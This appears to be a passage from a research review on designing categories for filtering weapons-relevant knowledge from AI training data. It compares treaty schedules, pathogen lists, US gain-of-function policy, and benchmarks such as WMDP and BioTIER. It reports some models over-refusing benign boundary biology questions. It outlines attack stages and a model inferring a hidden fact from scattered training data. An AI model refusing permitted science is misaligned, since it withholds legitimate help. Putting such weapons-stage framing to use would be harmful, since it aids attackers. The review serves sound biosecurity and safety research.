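| 3 | "might" enable use as a weapon | often in large commercial quantities |

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts some chemicals that armies have used as weapons in Schedule 1 and others in Schedule 3, depending largely on how much industry needs them. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers use it to make plastics. The schedules therefore rank chemicals partly by how much legitimate use a restriction would disrupt. A developer could apply the same principle to training text and filter most strictly where few people need the knowledge for legitimate purposes.

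Other parts of the system would not work for text. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine need not declare them, but a synthesis method has no small, safe quantity. A list of chemicals also cannot separate a paper on making a nerve agent from one on treating its victims, because both name the same substance.

The treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose, and the annex states that the schedules do not define them. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that under this "general-purpose criterion", any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to hurt people (The Trench, *What is a chemical weapon?*). OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian government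 did so in the town of Douma (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*).

The criterion lets the treaty cover chemicals that nobody thought to list. It works because investigators can examine what someone did with a chemical. But a developer deciding whether to keep a document about chlorine, which is most likely about water treatment, can't know what a future user of the model will intend.

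Some omissions from the schedules were deliberate. Western governments knew by the 1990s about the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. Costanzi and Koblentz report that these governments kept the Novichoks out of the treaty negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new kind of weapon. But a former Soviet chemist revealed the agents' structures in a 2009 book. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. A woman in a nearby town later died after spraying her wrists with the same kind of agent from a discarded perfume bottle.

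The treaty's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, their first change to the schedules. For about ten years before that, a training filter that used the schedules as its keyword list would have flagged papers on older nerve agents but might have kept the book. The amendment also left out at least one known Novichok family. The agent that poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020 appears to have been an unlisted type.

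UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asked whether the amendment had solved the treaty's deeper compliance problems or only masked them temporarily. New chemicals will keep appearing, and the schedules may not cover them. An AI working group, in a report published by the OPCW (2026), found that AI tools could help the organisation anticipate threats that the schedules miss, but warned that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals.

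### Lists of pathogens and equipment

The US Select Agent list names pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register with the government, restrict access and keep them secure. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among some 40 countries and the European Union, agrees on common export control lists. These cover pathogens, toxins, the ingredients of chemical weapons, and dual-use equipment such as certain fermenters and chemical reactors. Listing equipment gives officials a chance to notice a weapons programme before it acquires a listed pathogen or makes a listed chemical.

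These lists are easy to apply. Two people with little training would nearly always agree on whether a document names a listed pathogen, and a computer could check billions of pages for the names. But a pathogen's name is a poor guide to how dangerous a document is, because it also appears in vaccine trials, outbreak reports, veterinary manuals and victims' obituaries. A paper describing a general technique for altering viruses may mention only a harmless laboratory strain, even though the technique would work on many dangerous ones.

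Lists also lag behind events. The virus that causes Covid-19 was on no list before it appeared. In 2021 the US added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the virus to the Select Agent list, but not the virus itself. Leaving it off was reasonable for a rule about possession, since hospitals all over the country were handling samples, but it does not mean that research on the virus is safe.

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004, distinguishes between the risk that somebody could steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory and the risk that research results could help somebody create a new one. Controls on possession reduce the first risk but do much less about the second, which is closer to the risk that training data filtering addresses.

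### The seven experiments of concern

The National Academies' report is usually called the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the chair of its committee. The committee proposed reviewing seven classes of experiment, whatever organism they involved, before scientists carried them out or published them in full. US policy in 2026 still uses a similar list.

| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
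| making a vaccine ineffective | disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs | making an agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures |
| making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | increasing the harm an agent does |
| making a pathogen more transmissible | making an agent more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse |
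| changing which hosts a pathogen infects | changing which hosts or tissues an agent infects |
| evading diagnosis or detection | evading detection (listed with resistance to treatments) |
| turning an agent or toxin into a weapon, including by synthesising smallpox | recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |
| no equivalent | making a population more susceptible to an agent |

Sorting by result catches work that a list of pathogens would miss, such as an experiment that makes an obscure animal virus infect people. But someone has to predict or recognise the result. A labeller can search for the word "anthrax", but needs to understand virology to see that a change to a surface protein might help a virus infect a new species. The Fink committee proposed that local biosafety committees review experiments first and refer difficult cases to a national committee. Committees can review research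 proposals, which arrive a few at a time, but not hundreds of millions of web pages.

The committee also meant its seven classes to start a discussion. It wrote that it preferred improving communication between scientists and government to finding and prohibiting areas of research. It expected local reviewers to let most proposals go ahead or refer them to a higher level, and only occasionally to find one forbidden. A developer that removed every paper in the seven classes would therefore be much stricter than the committee. It would lose papers on how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and doctors need that research to choose treatments.

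The committee also considered the list incomplete and thought it would eventually have to grow. It covered only threats from microbes and their products, and only experiments that were feasible or that the committee expected to become feasible soon. The committee asked for more detailed guidelines for the people applying the list.

The committee favoured voluntary review of publications by scientists and journals. It opposed creating a class of "sensitive but unclassified" biological information, because "inevitably general and vague categories" might discourage research on defences against biological weapons. At the time, it judged this a greater risk than accidentally publishing something dangerous. A training filter is less intrusive, since it leaves papers in journals for scientists to read, but a vague category would still remove useful science from the training data.

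### US research policy in late 2026

After the dispute over the H5N1 papers, the US government combined the two approaches. Its 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern" applied to seven kinds of experiment, but only when they involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, none of which was a coronavirus. Requiring both conditions kept the policy narrow and fairly easy to apply, but it left out dangerous experiments on everything else. In 2017 the government added guidance on funding research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. That year, a new National Academies report found serious shortcomings in official efforts to prevent the misuse of biological research, according to WRVO's *Efforts To Prevent Misuse Of Biomedical Research Fall Short* (2017).

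A policy published in 2024 brought the two areas under one system of review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

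The White House approved the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 but does not change the Select Agent rules or export controls. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the new review bodies exist. As of December 2026, American researchers therefore have a new definition but may not yet have a working system for applying it.

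Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. Work on a biological agent must meet two conditions to count as dangerous gain-of-function research and so lose federal funding. First, it must aim for, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes in the table. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses to farming. Research that only has the potential to meet the definition can receive funding after review by an independent federal body.

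The first condition excludes very little. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microbe that can harm a person, animal or plant, or spoil food or equipment. Growing a mould that resists a common fungicide would meet the first condition. Whether an experiment is covered therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which requires a prediction. An experiment has "the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The reviewers of student biology projects showed that experts can differ widely on such questions even when given a definition.

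The penalties may also affect how scientists answer. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe. The policy has no matching audit of projects that researchers wrongly declare risky, so cautious scientists will probably report too much. If a developer used their declarations as training labels, its classifier would also label too much work risky.

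The policy recognises that knowledge can cause harm, since its examples of negative consequences include an information hazard. However, it does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. The restrictions apply once someone plans to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to monitor AI in this field without banning its use in hazardous projects. A funding agency can wait until a design reaches the laboratory, but a developer choosing training data would want to filter out the design itself.

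### Secret information and published information

US nuclear secrecy law works differently because it restricts the information directly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. People often call this information "born secret" because it falls into the category as soon as someone creates it, without an official having to classify it.

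The definition is very broad, but it can't stop people from working out secrets for themselves. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret information to design a nuclear bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No single public document had given the secret away, and a training filter that judges documents one at a time can likewise miss information that is dangerous only when combined.

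Restricted Data is of little practical use as a filter category. Most of what the government has kept secret is not on the web, so a developer will not collect it. Leaked or independently discovered Restricted Data may be on the web, but it would not be marked as such. A developer could ask officials whether a particular page contains Restricted Data, but a direct answer might itself reveal a secret.

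Export controls cover more subjects. US rules restrict sending technical data abroad, or sharing it with foreigners in the US, if it is needed to develop, produce or use listed goods. The rules generally exempt published information and the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The Australia Group's controls on technology have similar exemptions. These exemptions fit the Reagan administration's 1985 principle, which the Fink committee endorsed, that fundamental research should be as free of restrictions as possible and that the government should classify anything it needs to control.

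The exemptions make sense for a customs service, which would gain nothing by stopping a traveller from carrying a journal that anyone can read online. They also protect free speech and science. But developers take most pretraining text from the public web, so a filter that copied the exemptions would let through nearly all the text it was meant to screen.

The scope of the exemptions is not always clear. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing his H5N1 paper abroad, and in 2013 a Dutch court agreed that the work did not qualify as basic research. A higher court later set that ruling aside without settling the question. The dispute doesn't matter for filtering training data, because a model learns the same things from the paper whether the research is basic or applied and whether or not its author held a licence.

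### Bostrom's information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) classifies harmful knowledge without regard to its legal status. His information hazards include true information that does harm directly and information that helps someone do harm. Part of his typology sorts them by how the information passes from one person to another.

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a bomb blueprint.
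- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which known ideas are especially dangerous.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, such as a bad role model.
- A signalling hazard comes from what an action or statement reveals about the person behind it.
- An evocation hazard comes from a vivid presentation that stirs up harmful states of mind.

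Platforms worry a lot about imitation and vivid presentation, as YouTube's warnings on dangerous stunts and its rules on graphic violence suggest. Data, ideas and attention matter more for weapons. Data is probably the easiest of these to filter because a protocol or a sequence has a recognisable form, whereas an idea can fit into one sentence of a review article. Bostrom points out that just showing something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can encourage others to try it.

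Attention hazards cast doubt on the exemptions for published work. Bostrom argues that an idea can do further harm even after it is public. Someone who wants to cause a disaster faces a huge number of possible methods, most of them unpromising, and benefits from anything that narrows the search. A capable language model can narrow it by picking out the few relevant papers from the millions it has learned from. So a document that adds almost nothing to the danger in a library may add more once a model has learned from it.

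Bostrom's typology is not a guide to what to remove, and he did not intend it as one. It covers film spoilers as well as engineered pathogens, and he explicitly leaves aside how common or serious each kind of harm is. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. He also warns that secrecy has often served the people who keep the secrets, and that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it.

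That last warning also applies to filters, because a developer that published an exact description of the weapons knowledge it removed would show attackers what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues largely avoided this problem by filtering proxy knowledge, but a developer filtering the most dangerous material would have to keep parts of its definitions private.

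## What categories have been designed for dangerous knowledge in AI models?

Since 2024, specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security have drawn up categories of dangerous knowledge specifically for AI models. They had to do this without publishing the knowledge itself, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for proxy knowledge instead. Its 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000 to develop and measure what a model knows, not what it refuses to answer.

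### Proxies for dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. Models should keep general knowledge, such as how a cell produces energy. The team's test covers the middle level, such as advanced virology and the analysis of software for weaknesses. It leaves out the most hazardous level, which includes instructions for making a particular pathogen and methods of attacking a power grid.

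The team expected a model without this intermediate knowledge to also lack much of the most hazardous knowledge, because the two are connected. Research on making pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to designing new viruses. It is hard to build a cyberweapon without understanding its components. Some chemistry topics range from harmless to very dangerous, so the team wrote questions near the dividing line.

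At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers advised on export controls. The team withdrew 122 biology questions as too sensitive, then used them privately to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive ones. Two language models each scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team applied a method for making them forget hazardous knowledge.

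This is encouraging, but the method also greatly reduced knowledge of introductory virology, so it may have lowered both scores by removing virology in general. A more precise method or filter might remove the answers to the public questions and leave the answers to the withheld ones.

### Steps towards a weapon

To decide what to ask, the specialists worked out the stages of an attack and wrote questions about each.

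| Subject | Questions | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | choosing a threat, designing it, building it, testing it, releasing it |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | studying the target, finding weaknesses and preparing the attack, breaking in, keeping control |
| Chemistry | 412 | obtaining ingredients, synthesis, purification, transport, use |

Later researchers have worked with a smaller version. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

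The coverage is deliberately uneven. About two thirds of the cybersecurity questions (1,455) concern finding weaknesses and preparing an attack. Li and colleagues concentrated on this stage because it is often the hardest, and because people with much less skill can use an attack tool once somebody has built it. They limited the biology material on releasing pathogens to avoid revealing sensitive information.

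Some of the choices in WMDP are debatable. Its biology set includes 345 questions on viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research has great value for gene therapy, but believe that wide public access to it has little value and could do harm. A university that teaches gene therapy might well disagree. The *Deep Ignorance* filter relied on papers collected for WMDP, so it may reflect the same judgement.

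### BioTIER's three sets

WMDP does not rank its questions by severity, so it offers little help in deciding which knowledge to withhold from everyone and which to withhold only from the public. BioTIER (Marshall et al.), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in July 2026, makes that distinction and divides its questions into three sets.

| Set | Questions | Examples of subjects | Recommended treatment |
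|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | obtaining dangerous live pathogens; evading checks on orders for synthetic DNA | remove from training data; refuse everyone except vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | general methods of virus engineering; toxin design | answer vetted researchers only |
| Related Biology | 144 | immunology; cell biology; basic virology | always answer |

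The sets reflect the scale of possible harm better than a single "biological weapons" category does. Toxin design, for example, is in the middle set, which makes sense because toxins are not contagious. One of the 17 themes in Catastrophe Avoidance covers early steps towards mirror life, which means organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules. These organisms do not exist yet, so a list of known pathogens would not include them.

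Related Biology has 24 themes with six questions each. Ten of the themes are "close to boundary", meaning they approach a risky subject at a general level. For example, a model should explain how vaccines work or discuss the history of biological weapons treaties.

A separate tag marks questions about pathogens and toxins on the US Select Agent list or the Australia Group's lists. A company could use this tag to keep refusing questions about listed agents even when a vetted researcher asks. Each question also has labels for practicality (from conceptual to directly usable) and for the asker's apparent skill. Experts assigned the questions to sets, but Google's Gemini models assigned these two labels.

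### What 52 models refused

Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. Unless a company's filter had blocked the response, three smaller models decided by majority vote whether it contained the substance of what the question asked for.

Correct refusal rates on the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only ten of the 398 restricted questions drew refusals from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Nine of those questions were in Catastrophe Avoidance, and the other concerned a listed agent.

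Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, and its mistakes clustered in the themes close to the boundary. It refused about 34 of the 144 questions on average. If all of those were among the 60 boundary questions, it refused more than half of that group, and its performance on general biology questions may have suffered very little.

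Nearly all the models did badly on one Catastrophe Avoidance theme. It accounted for 42–45% of the restricted questions that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused, and most of the 52 models answered every question in it. Marshall and colleagues withheld the theme's name for safety, a sensible precaution against what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Without the name, however, outsiders cannot judge whether the models missed a real danger or SecureBio defined the theme too broadly.

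### Why refusals reveal little about training data

A refusal may come from a model's training or from a separate filter that its developer runs. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its rate of correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Almost all of the July refusals came from Google's interface to the model, whereas none had in the earlier test. A change like this can protect the public without removing any knowledge from the model's weights.

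BioTIER's graders looked for a substantive answer but did not check whether it was correct. If a developer had filtered out all the dangerous biology, the model might still guess confidently, and BioTIER would count that as a failure to refuse. The filtered model could therefore score worse than one that has extensive dangerous knowledge but refuses to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose training data had passed through a biosecurity filter, correctly refused 47.1% of the restricted questions. That was the best result for any open-weight model, but it doesn't show what effect the filter had.

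The questions also differ greatly from training documents. One Catastrophe Avoidance theme covers how to judge whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, while a Related Biology theme covers how epidemiologists measure transmission. A chatbot can treat questions on the two themes differently, but the same textbook chapter might help to answer both, and a developer must keep or remove the whole chapter. BioTIER lists subjects to exclude, but does not provide the labelled documents that a developer would need to train and test a classifier.

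### Exclusions in biological models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so developers have to rely on controls outside the model or on the choice of training data.

The genome model Evo 2 was trained on more than 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes the excluded material more precisely as the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers kept the genomes of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

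Sorting viruses by host is easy to automate because databases record the hosts of known viruses. But the rule is crude, since it excludes viruses of garden plants along with smallpox and, on the more exact description, does not cover dangerous bacteria. *From prompts to genomes* reports that genome language models have produced working phages. Phages do not infect people, but the result suggests that keeping phages in the data lets a model learn a good deal about how a complete virus fits together.

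Other developers have chosen different exclusions. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences from viruses and from listed agents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* sets out a nested series of possible exclusions, from influenza A alone to all viral proteins. The widest also removes similar proteins from other organisms, from which a model might learn some of the same patterns.

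Some developers keep viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* justifies this partly by noting that only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. That is a weak argument, because the developers would have lost very little by excluding so few. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* argues that its model analyses sequences and does not write new ones. This is a better reason, though it depends on what other people later build with the model.

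Anyone who has the missing data may also be able to undo a developer's exclusion by training the model further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2's exclusion did not withstand further training on viral sequences. This is one argument for restricting access to the data itself.

### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for newly created biological data. The levels sort data by what it is likely to enable an AI model to do. They are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

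| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | anything not covered below | unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | how viruses with pandemic potential in animals change hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | users with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | approval of the intended use |
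| BDL-4 | what makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would bring their programs to a secure computing centre instead of downloading the data. Most biological data would remain at BDL-0.

Of the taxonomies described here, this one most directly addresses what a model will gain from the data, which is what a developer filtering training data needs to know. The answer is still partly a guess, because Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does, such as how well a variant binds to human cells, are especially important for dangerous capabilities. They note that some models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If models can infer enough from sequences, the levels will need revising, because plain sequences are at BDL-1.

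The definitions are also less precise than they look. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policy as vague for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define all four restricted levels. They recognise that the levels need more work, and want an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn them into objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. As written, the restricted levels cover only viruses, so data on the anthrax bacterium would be at BDL-0.

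Restricting access to pathogen data can hinder the response to an epidemic. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. This seems reasonable during the outbreak, but a model trained on the data would retain what it had learned after the restrictions returned. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* also reports doubts about whether excluding pathogen data would greatly limit dangerous capabilities, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

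*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a January 2026 proposal from the biosecurity programme NTI|bio, recommends restricting access to biological AI tools according to the risk of each tool. This scheme could work together with the data levels, but only the data levels classify what goes into a model.

### Chemistry, nuclear weapons and cyber offence

WMDP, BioTIER and the data levels do not provide a graded taxonomy for any of these three subjects that sets apart the most dangerous knowledge for exclusion. WMDP's chemistry questions come closest to a starting point, but they mix chemical weapons with explosives, and nearly a third (130 of 412) cover general knowledge. Li and colleagues did not try to make models forget the chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the damage to general abilities. DualChem also has a taxonomy of chemistry questions, but it is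 for testing chatbots.

WMDP has no nuclear or radiological section, and the other two schemes cover only biology. Marshall and colleagues mention FORTRESS, a 2025 chatbot test that covers CBRN weapons, political violence and other crimes. They also suggest that BioTIER's structure might suit chemical and radiological knowledge, where a small amount of high-risk material sits within a much larger body of legitimate science, though someone would still have to write the themes for those fields.

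For cyber offence, WMDP draws on descriptions of how attackers operate from the defence company Lockheed Martin and the research organisation MITRE. Both divide an attack into stages to help defenders recognise what an intruder is doing. Used as filter categories, these stages would cover much of ordinary computing. WMDP has 790 questions on reviewing code, for example, and a model that could not understand code would be useless to a programmer. Li and colleagues warn that removing such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving security professionals access to an unrestricted model, as BioTIER would do for vetted biologists.

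### Agent, method, step, actionability and skill

The schemes differ most in the feature they use to recognise danger. Agents are the easiest to identify, but BioTIER's tags suggest that a list of agents is a poor guide to severity. Listed agents appear in 92 of the 149 Biomedical DURC questions (62%) but only 82 of the 249 Catastrophe Avoidance questions (33%). A filter that searched for their names would therefore probably find a larger share of the moderately dangerous material than of the most dangerous material.

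Sorting by method catches techniques that work on unlisted agents. But vaccine developers and attackers may use the same technique, which is a good reason to put general virus engineering in the middle set.

Sorting knowledge by the steps towards a weapon helps a developer find gaps and suggests where a filter could do the most good. Suppose an attack takes five steps and somebody has an 80% chance of managing each. The chance of managing all five is about 33% (0.8⁵). If a filter cuts the chance at one step to 20%, the total falls to about 8% (0.8⁴ × 0.2). A developer might therefore reduce the risk a lot by filtering strictly for one difficult step and leaving the rest of the science unfiltered. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't find another way past the difficult one.

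Actionability, or how directly somebody could use a text, is closer to uplift. Developers already seem to differ on how much it matters. Marshall and colleagues found that, apart from how often models refused, the main difference was that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A conceptual text in training data may be more dangerous than it looks, because a capable model might work out a procedure from the theory.

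Skill is the hardest principle to apply to training data. BioTIER's labels describe the person who seems to be asking, but a developer filtering documents would have to judge whom each document could help. A beginner's laboratory manual might help a novice a great deal and an expert not at all, while a new finding about how a virus spreads might help only an expert. Removing the manual could hinder many more potential attackers than removing the finding, but it would also keep basic biology from every student who uses the model.

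## Which distinctions do the moderation categories miss?

Biosecurity specialists sort dangerous knowledge by features such as the pathogen, the method and how directly somebody could use it, while moderation categories are mostly based on a text's tone, its subject and its author's apparent purpose. A developer can see how much this matters by checking whether the two approaches would remove the same documents.

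### Six documents under four schemes

The table applies four schemes to six documents, each described only by its kind. Maini and colleagues used a suitability scale from 0 (suitable for children) to 5 (highly unsafe). Mendu and colleagues sort web pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic, and recommend removing only the Toxic ones. AILuminate, the MLCommons chatbot test, sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable. BioTIER sorts biology into Catastrophe Avoidance, Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) and Related Biology.

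We assigned the labels by applying the published definitions ourselves, and the schemes' makers might disagree with some of them. AILuminate is for chatbots' answers and BioTIER is for questions put to chatbots, so the table treats each document as if it were a chatbot's answer. "No answer" means the scheme does not cover the subject.

| Document | Suitability scale | Safe/Topical/Toxic | AILuminate | BioTIER |
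|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rant praising a gas attack | 4, or 5 with threats or hate speech | Toxic | unacceptable (violent crimes) | no answer |
| News report of a gas attack | 3 | Topical | acceptable | no answer |
| Microbiology textbook | 0 | Safe | acceptable | mostly Related Biology |
| Neutrally written paper on altering a dangerous pathogen | probably 0 | Safe or Topical | unclear | Catastrophe Avoidance or Biomedical DURC |
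| Penetration-testing guide | unclear, anywhere from 0 to 5 | Topical | unclear | no answer |
| Post on how to make a small explosive | 5 | probably Toxic | unacceptable (hazard unclear) | no answer |

The suitability scale ranks these documents in nearly the reverse order of their catastrophic risk. The pathogen paper probably scores the same as the textbook, and the news report scores worse than both. A developer that removed everything scored 3 or more would lose the news report and keep the paper. Mendu and colleagues' scheme would improve on this by keeping the news report, but it would also keep the paper.

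AILuminate's categories might cover the paper, depending on whether the methods in it count as uncommon knowledge and would help somebody create a biological weapon. A labeller would need to know some virology to tell.

The suitability scale has no rule for acts that are legal only with permission, such as hacking a system to test its security. A scoring model could therefore treat a penetration-testing guide as harmless or as instructions for a crime.

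The post about the small explosive is clearly objectionable, but it is hard to classify because AILuminate's weapons hazard covers "high-yield" explosives. It may belong under violent crimes or nonviolent crimes instead. The choice of category makes no difference to a chatbot test, but it would matter to a developer that wanted a stricter threshold for weapons of mass destruction than for pipe bombs.

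Only BioTIER clearly separates the pathogen paper from the textbook. But a single label for a whole textbook is too simple, because some textbooks describe methods similar to isolating live pathogens from samples, which BioTIER places in its middle set. BioTIER also does not cover four of the six documents, so a developer could not rely on it alone.

### Tone and technical content

Maini and colleagues' instructions to their scoring model include a one-sentence call to overthrow a corrupt government as a worked example. The call scores 4, although it contains no usable information.

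The training data also favoured examples with a hostile tone. To give the classifier more unsafe examples, the researchers supplemented 30,000 ordinary web pages with 3,000 posts from the message board 4chan, 3,000 toxic statements from a research dataset and 3,000 toxic online comments. These additions are good examples of abuse, but they probably include very few methods sections from scientific papers, so the classifier had little chance to learn that a polite text can be dangerous.

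Marshall and colleagues varied the tone of BioTIER's questions from academic to casual to urgent, and sometimes avoided naming a pathogen, so that a model could not score well just by refusing questions with alarming words in them. Tone plays no part in the government lists of pathogens and chemicals.

AILuminate treats an answer about weapons as unacceptable if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" creating them, so praise for a bomb-maker and a working recipe get the same label. A company is right to want neither from its chatbot, but only the recipe adds to what a model can help someone do. AILuminate also lets characters in a story say things that a chatbot may not say itself. For example, a character may encourage an accomplice to rob a bank. This exception is sensible for encouragement, but an accurate procedure would be just as useful if a character in a novel recited it.

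People who classify AI harms have known for years that true information can be dangerous regardless of intent. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) included a class for information hazards, a concept taken from Bostrom, and noted that they can cause harm without malice from the developer or a mistake by the user. But two of the three risks in that class concerned privacy, and the third concerned sensitive information in general.

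### Subject and usable detail

A filter that removes a whole subject will remove its textbooks along with its hazardous papers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in dual-use fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so keywords cannot separate them. They often differ in how much a reader could do with the text.

The suitability scale does take detail into account, since instructions for a harmful act score higher than a brief mention of one. But research on a pathogen is usually legal, so even a very detailed paper could score 0.

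AILuminate draws the distinction more directly, allowing a chatbot to describe how people create or use indiscriminate weapons but not to enable anyone to create them. The judge still has to decide when a description becomes help, which the definitions do not settle for any particular science.

BioTIER treats subject and detail separately. It assigns each question to a set by theme, so even a conceptual question can be in the most restricted set. The older weapons lists handle this distinction less well, since a list of pathogens or chemicals doesn't specify a level of detail.

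The level of detail also varies within a document, and American rules on government secrets allow for this. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) required officials to mark which portions of a document are classified. If the secrets are only a small part of the document, officials should put them in a separate addendum where practicable. Rathi and Radford follow a similar logic when they filter single tokens.

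*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping the hazardous sentences and putting a special marker before each one during training. The model keeps the knowledge and is meant to refuse more selectively. This could suit a company that runs its own model but is much less suitable for open-weight models. Somebody still has to decide which sentences to mark.

### Facts that are dangerous only in combination

All four schemes in the table classify one text at a time, so none would flag a group of documents that are dangerous only in combination.

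A similar problem arises in privacy, where *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls a harm compositional if every step is legal and necessary but the steps together hurt someone. In its example, a person tells a friend something in confidence, the friend mentions it at dinner, and another guest repeats it to the person's employer. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps would find nothing wrong with it.

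Governments have faced the same problem with secrets. Under Obama's classification order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a relationship that meets the standard for secrecy and that no single fact reveals. Classifying the collection can help even though an adversary could gather the same facts, because the adversary would have to know which ones to gather, and a connection that is obscure when they are scattered can be obvious when they are together. A developer that trains a model on much of the web has already gathered such facts.

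*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact that none of its training documents states. The researchers generated documents that depended on a hidden fact and trained a model on them. They then asked it questions of a different kind that it could answer well only if it had inferred the fact.

In one task, the hidden fact was that "City 50337" is Paris. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between this city and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle on the globe, and three such circles usually meet at a single point. After training, the model could often say which country City 50337 was in and what people eat there, without seeing any of the distances again or reasoning in writing.

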